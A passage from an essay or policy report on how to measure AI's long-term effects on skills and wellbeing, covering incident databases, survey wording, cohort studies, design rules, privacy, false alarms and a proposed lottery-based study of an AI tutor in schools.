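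Counts can also mislead about the events they include, as the self-harm entries in the AI Incident Database did. A similar search of the OECD's incident monitor found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general reports, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

New reporting laws will fill little of this gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain systems, but the authorities that receive the reports have no duty to combine or publish them. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply to only a few leading developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control.

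Some slow harms enter the record only when they end in tragedy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. In one, a fourteen-year-old talked to a companion chatbot for months before his death by suicide. The paper points out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A child who becomes just as dependent on a chatbot but never reaches a crisis is unlikely to appear in any database.

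Searching social media is faster, and Rowe and colleagues found concerns on Reddit that experts' lists had missed, such as particular kinds of privacy violation. But people post only about what they notice, so an accountant who no longer spots errors won't complain about missing them. The tool that classifies the posts can also drift. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, used a version of Google's Gemini. If researchers switched to a newer model every year, the number of cases classified as harmful could change even if the posts did not. They could check for this by having each new model classify the same set of human-labelled posts.

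A change in survey wording has already caused a jump of this kind in economic statistics. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in the production of goods and services" and began asking about "any business function". Goldschlag reports that the share of firms using AI went from 10% to 17% as a result. By February 2026 it was 18%. Comparing September with February would suggest that AI use had nearly doubled in five months, but it had risen by only about one point under the new wording.

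Estimates of how many businesses used AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%, depending on the definition and on who answers. Staff may not know that their software contains AI. Even if surveys keep asking the same question, the longer a firm has used AI, the harder it is for managers to say what AI changed.

AI companies' own reports, such as the Anthropic Economic Index and OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT use, show in great detail which tasks people bring to their systems. But they cover only each company's own users, and they can't show what those users can do after they close the chat window. Goldschlag also warns that a company can stop publishing whenever publishing no longer benefits it. He wants AI companies to share data with statistical agencies, which could match it with employment records under strict privacy rules.

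### Studies that follow people for decades

The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a US nonprofit, has announced a study that is meant to last a century. *The AI Century Study* describes a plan to follow children who grow up with AI, along with their families, through school, work and civic life, using surveys, interviews and official records of education, employment and health. AIR says it will publish findings as they emerge, and that no partner will be able to compromise its independence, though it may accept private-sector funding.

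The parents may be as useful as the children, because many of them finished school before chatbots existed. The study will also include places with poor access to technology, where exposure to AI may be lower. But it will only observe, so if children who use AI heavily do worse at school, AIR won't know whether AI caused this or whether struggling children turned to AI. Surveys and records will also miss lost skills unless researchers test what participants can do unaided.

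The study is still at an early stage. A job advertisement on Built In, *Project Director, AI Century Study*, sought someone to lead it. Stanford's similarly named One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence assesses the development of AI and does not follow a group of families. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, covers its latest report.

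A quicker option is to add questions to a survey that is about to begin. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has followed groups of young Americans since 1979 and plans to start interviewing a new group in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes asking the new group how often they use generative AI for work or school, what their employer or teachers think of it, and whether it has changed their tasks. The survey would combine their answers with decades of information about their pay, education and health.

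The proposed wording shows how hard it is to get a first round right. The highest category of use is "daily", so a pupil who asks one question a day would look the same as one who spends six hours a day with a chatbot. Students could answer that AI will have no effect on their job prospects, but people with jobs could only say that it will improve or worsen theirs, or that they don't know. Correcting these questions after 2027 would make later answers hard to compare with the first ones.

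Measuring skills without AI could give the new survey a longer baseline. Participants in the groups that began in 1979 and 1997 took a military aptitude test when they were young. If the 2027 group answered comparable questions without AI, researchers could compare three generations, though they would have to allow for changes in schooling.

Other countries have studies that could serve as a starting point. Japan has followed children born in 2001, who turned 15 before ChatGPT's launch, and children born in 2010, who turned 15 after it. Britain has followed people born in one week of March 1946 throughout their lives and has since begun studies of several younger cohorts. Around 2022 and 2023, when few people used chatbots, the OECD tested adults' literacy and numeracy in 31 countries and economies, including England, Japan and South Korea. Repeating some of those questions under the same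 conditions would show how adult skills have changed, but researchers would still need records of AI use to explain why.

### Design rules and what they prevent

Most of the failures described so far suggest a rule for a better study.

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Keep some questions and pass marks the same | Standards slip, and a lower standard looks like improvement |
| Archive work from before AI | Researchers take an already changed state as normal, as Kehoe did with lead |
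| Test people without AI | Good results with AI hide a lost skill |
| Record how much people use AI, and for what | Wider use looks like greater danger, or people's withdrawal looks like safety |
| Recruit people with low exposure now | Everyone shares the cause, so comparing them finds nothing |
| Record the age at which people first used AI | An average hides a loss among those who started young |
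| Set thresholds for action in advance | Officials reclassify each warning as acceptable |
| Keep the data independent of AI developers | The people who profit decide what the results mean |

Old work can serve as a baseline only if somebody marks it again. Suppose that teachers gave a set of essays an average of 60 out of 100 in 2021, and that essays on the same question average 63 in 2028. If the 2028 markers also receive the old essays, mixed in and undated, they might give them an average of 66. Judged by the same people, the new essays would be three points worse, even though the original marks suggested that writing had improved. The markers can read the original work, whereas survey respondents must remember their earlier state. Schools and exam boards often destroy old scripts after a fixed period, so less old work is available for comparison every year.

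People with little exposure to AI are also becoming rarer and less typical. Adults who still avoid it in 2030 may be older, poorer or more stubborn than everyone else. Better comparisons come from places that adopt the same tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their residents' abilities, such as a delayed contract. Places that adopt late will still have some AI, so researchers can measure the effect of more AI, but not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

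Monitoring needs to record age at first use separately from years of use, because at any given age, people who started younger have usually used AI for longer. At 16, a pupil who began at 8 has used AI for eight years, and one who began at 14 has used it for two. If the first pupil writes worse, either her early start or her longer use could explain it. Researchers can help separate these explanations by testing the second pupil again at 22, after eight years of use, and comparing each pupil's eight-year results with those of people the same age who have used AI very little.

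People who start using AI at different ages may also judge it by different standards. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, suggest that older adults have a more settled distinction between people and machines, and so may find revising it more disturbing. Younger people, who grew up with talking software, have less to revise. This hypothesis is untested, but if it is right, young people's calm about chatbots partly reflects the assumptions they started with.

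Thresholds can drift like any other standard. Kasirzadeh recommends updating critical thresholds regularly to reflect new developments and shifts in society. That is sensible when knowledge improves, as it did with lead, but a committee that resets the threshold after seeing the latest results may declare the present level acceptable. Publishing results against both the old and new thresholds for several rounds, with the reasons for the change, guards against this.

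Even a study independent of developers may not survive, because governments can cut its budget or dislike its results. Giving copies of the data to a statistics office and several universities would make it harder for any one of them to suppress the findings.

### Cost, privacy, old questions and false alarms

Long studies compete for money with projects whose benefits come sooner. Adding questions to existing surveys is much cheaper than recruiting new families, which is one reason Goldschlag and the Foundation for American Innovation both concentrate on surveys and records that governments already have. Unaided tests would still cost money, because somebody has to supervise them. Participants may also refuse to work without AI, as some of METR's developers did, so a study has to pay them properly and record who refuses.

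Privacy is a harder problem because the most useful records of exposure are people's conversations with chatbots, which can include their illnesses, debts and suicidal thoughts. Researchers rarely need the words of these conversations. Software on a participant's device could count the minutes spent asking for finished answers and the minutes spent asking for explanations, and send only the totals. This loses some detail, and protecting people in small groups loses more. In the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, about 28% of the state-level figures are missing because publishing them might reveal confidential information.

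Questions about AI will also become obsolete. A survey question from 2027 that names particular chatbots may mean little in 2040, but replacing it makes later results hard to compare with earlier ones. To measure the effect of the new wording, researchers can ask half of the participants the old version and half the new one for a few rounds. If 30% say yes to the old wording and 38% to the new, eight percentage points of the apparent rise after the switch come from the change in wording. Tests of skill need the same overlap between old and new versions. A question about reading a contract may stop mattering if nobody reads contracts, and researchers should then retire it for that reason, not because scores have fallen.

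A study that tracks many measures will raise false alarms. With 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given round, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring the same measure to cross its threshold in two independent rounds cuts this to about 5%, but delays a real warning by a round.

Warnings can also change what they describe. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. If researchers announced that chatbots were ruining children's reading, some parents would forbid chatbots and others would hire tutors, and the next round of monitoring would measure the effect of those reactions too. Acting on a false alarm can do harm, as happened with the swine flu vaccination of 1976. Crossing a threshold should therefore lead first to an investigation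 or a trial, unless the harm is severe or hard to reverse.

### A study that could start now

Suppose a government wants to provide an AI tutor to secondary schools but can't supply them all at once. It invites 200 schools to take part and draws lots to decide which half gets the tutor immediately and which half gets it three years later. Thirty eleven-year-olds from each school join the study, 6,000 in all.

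Before the lottery, each school hands over any pupils' work it still has from 2019 and 2022. The 2019 work matters because the pandemic had disrupted schooling by 2022. Every autumn, the new pupils answer some of the same questions without AI in a supervised room, and markers grade the old and new work together. Pupils also take a second set of tests with AI. For two weeks each year, software on their devices records how they use AI, and they note how many hours they spend with friends. Researchers also ask pupils when they first used a chatbot.

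Scores within a school tend to be similar, so 6,000 pupils give less information than 6,000 unconnected people. With *n* pupils in each half, *m* in each school, and a share ρ of the variation in scores lying between schools, the margin of error in standard deviations is approximately:

1.96 × √[(2/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)]

If ρ is 0.15, this comes to 0.12, so the study could detect a difference that moves an average pupil about five places in a class of 100. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores would make it more precise.

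The lottery can show what the tutor does over three years, but not what AI in general does, because pupils in the waiting schools will have chatbots at home. Comparing all the pupils' work with the archived work addresses that broader question less reliably, since schools change for many reasons between 2019 and 2030. If the lottery shows no harm but unaided work in every school has fallen well below the 2019 standard, the tutor probably isn't the cause, and researchers should look at what pupils do at home.

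A national statistics office would keep the data, and AI companies would neither fund the study nor approve its reports. The office would publish its threshold for action before the first test. For example, if unaided scores fell 0.15 standard deviations below those of the archived work in two successive rounds, the education ministry would have six months to publish an explanation and begin testing a remedy.

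A smaller group of 3,000 adults, drawn from an existing employment survey, could spend an hour each year on a paid task without AI, such as finding the mistakes in a short report. Assuming £150 a year per pupil, £100 per adult and £1 million for staff, the study would cost £2.2 million a year, not counting the tutor. Some participants would drop out, and if 5% left each year, about 60% would remain after ten years. Researchers would therefore need to recruit new eleven-year-olds regularly and find out what had happened to those who left.

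A government that couldn't afford all of this could start with the archive, because schools may have thrown away pupils' work from 2019 by 2030. It could add the rest later, since pupils can sit a test as easily in 2030 as in 2027.
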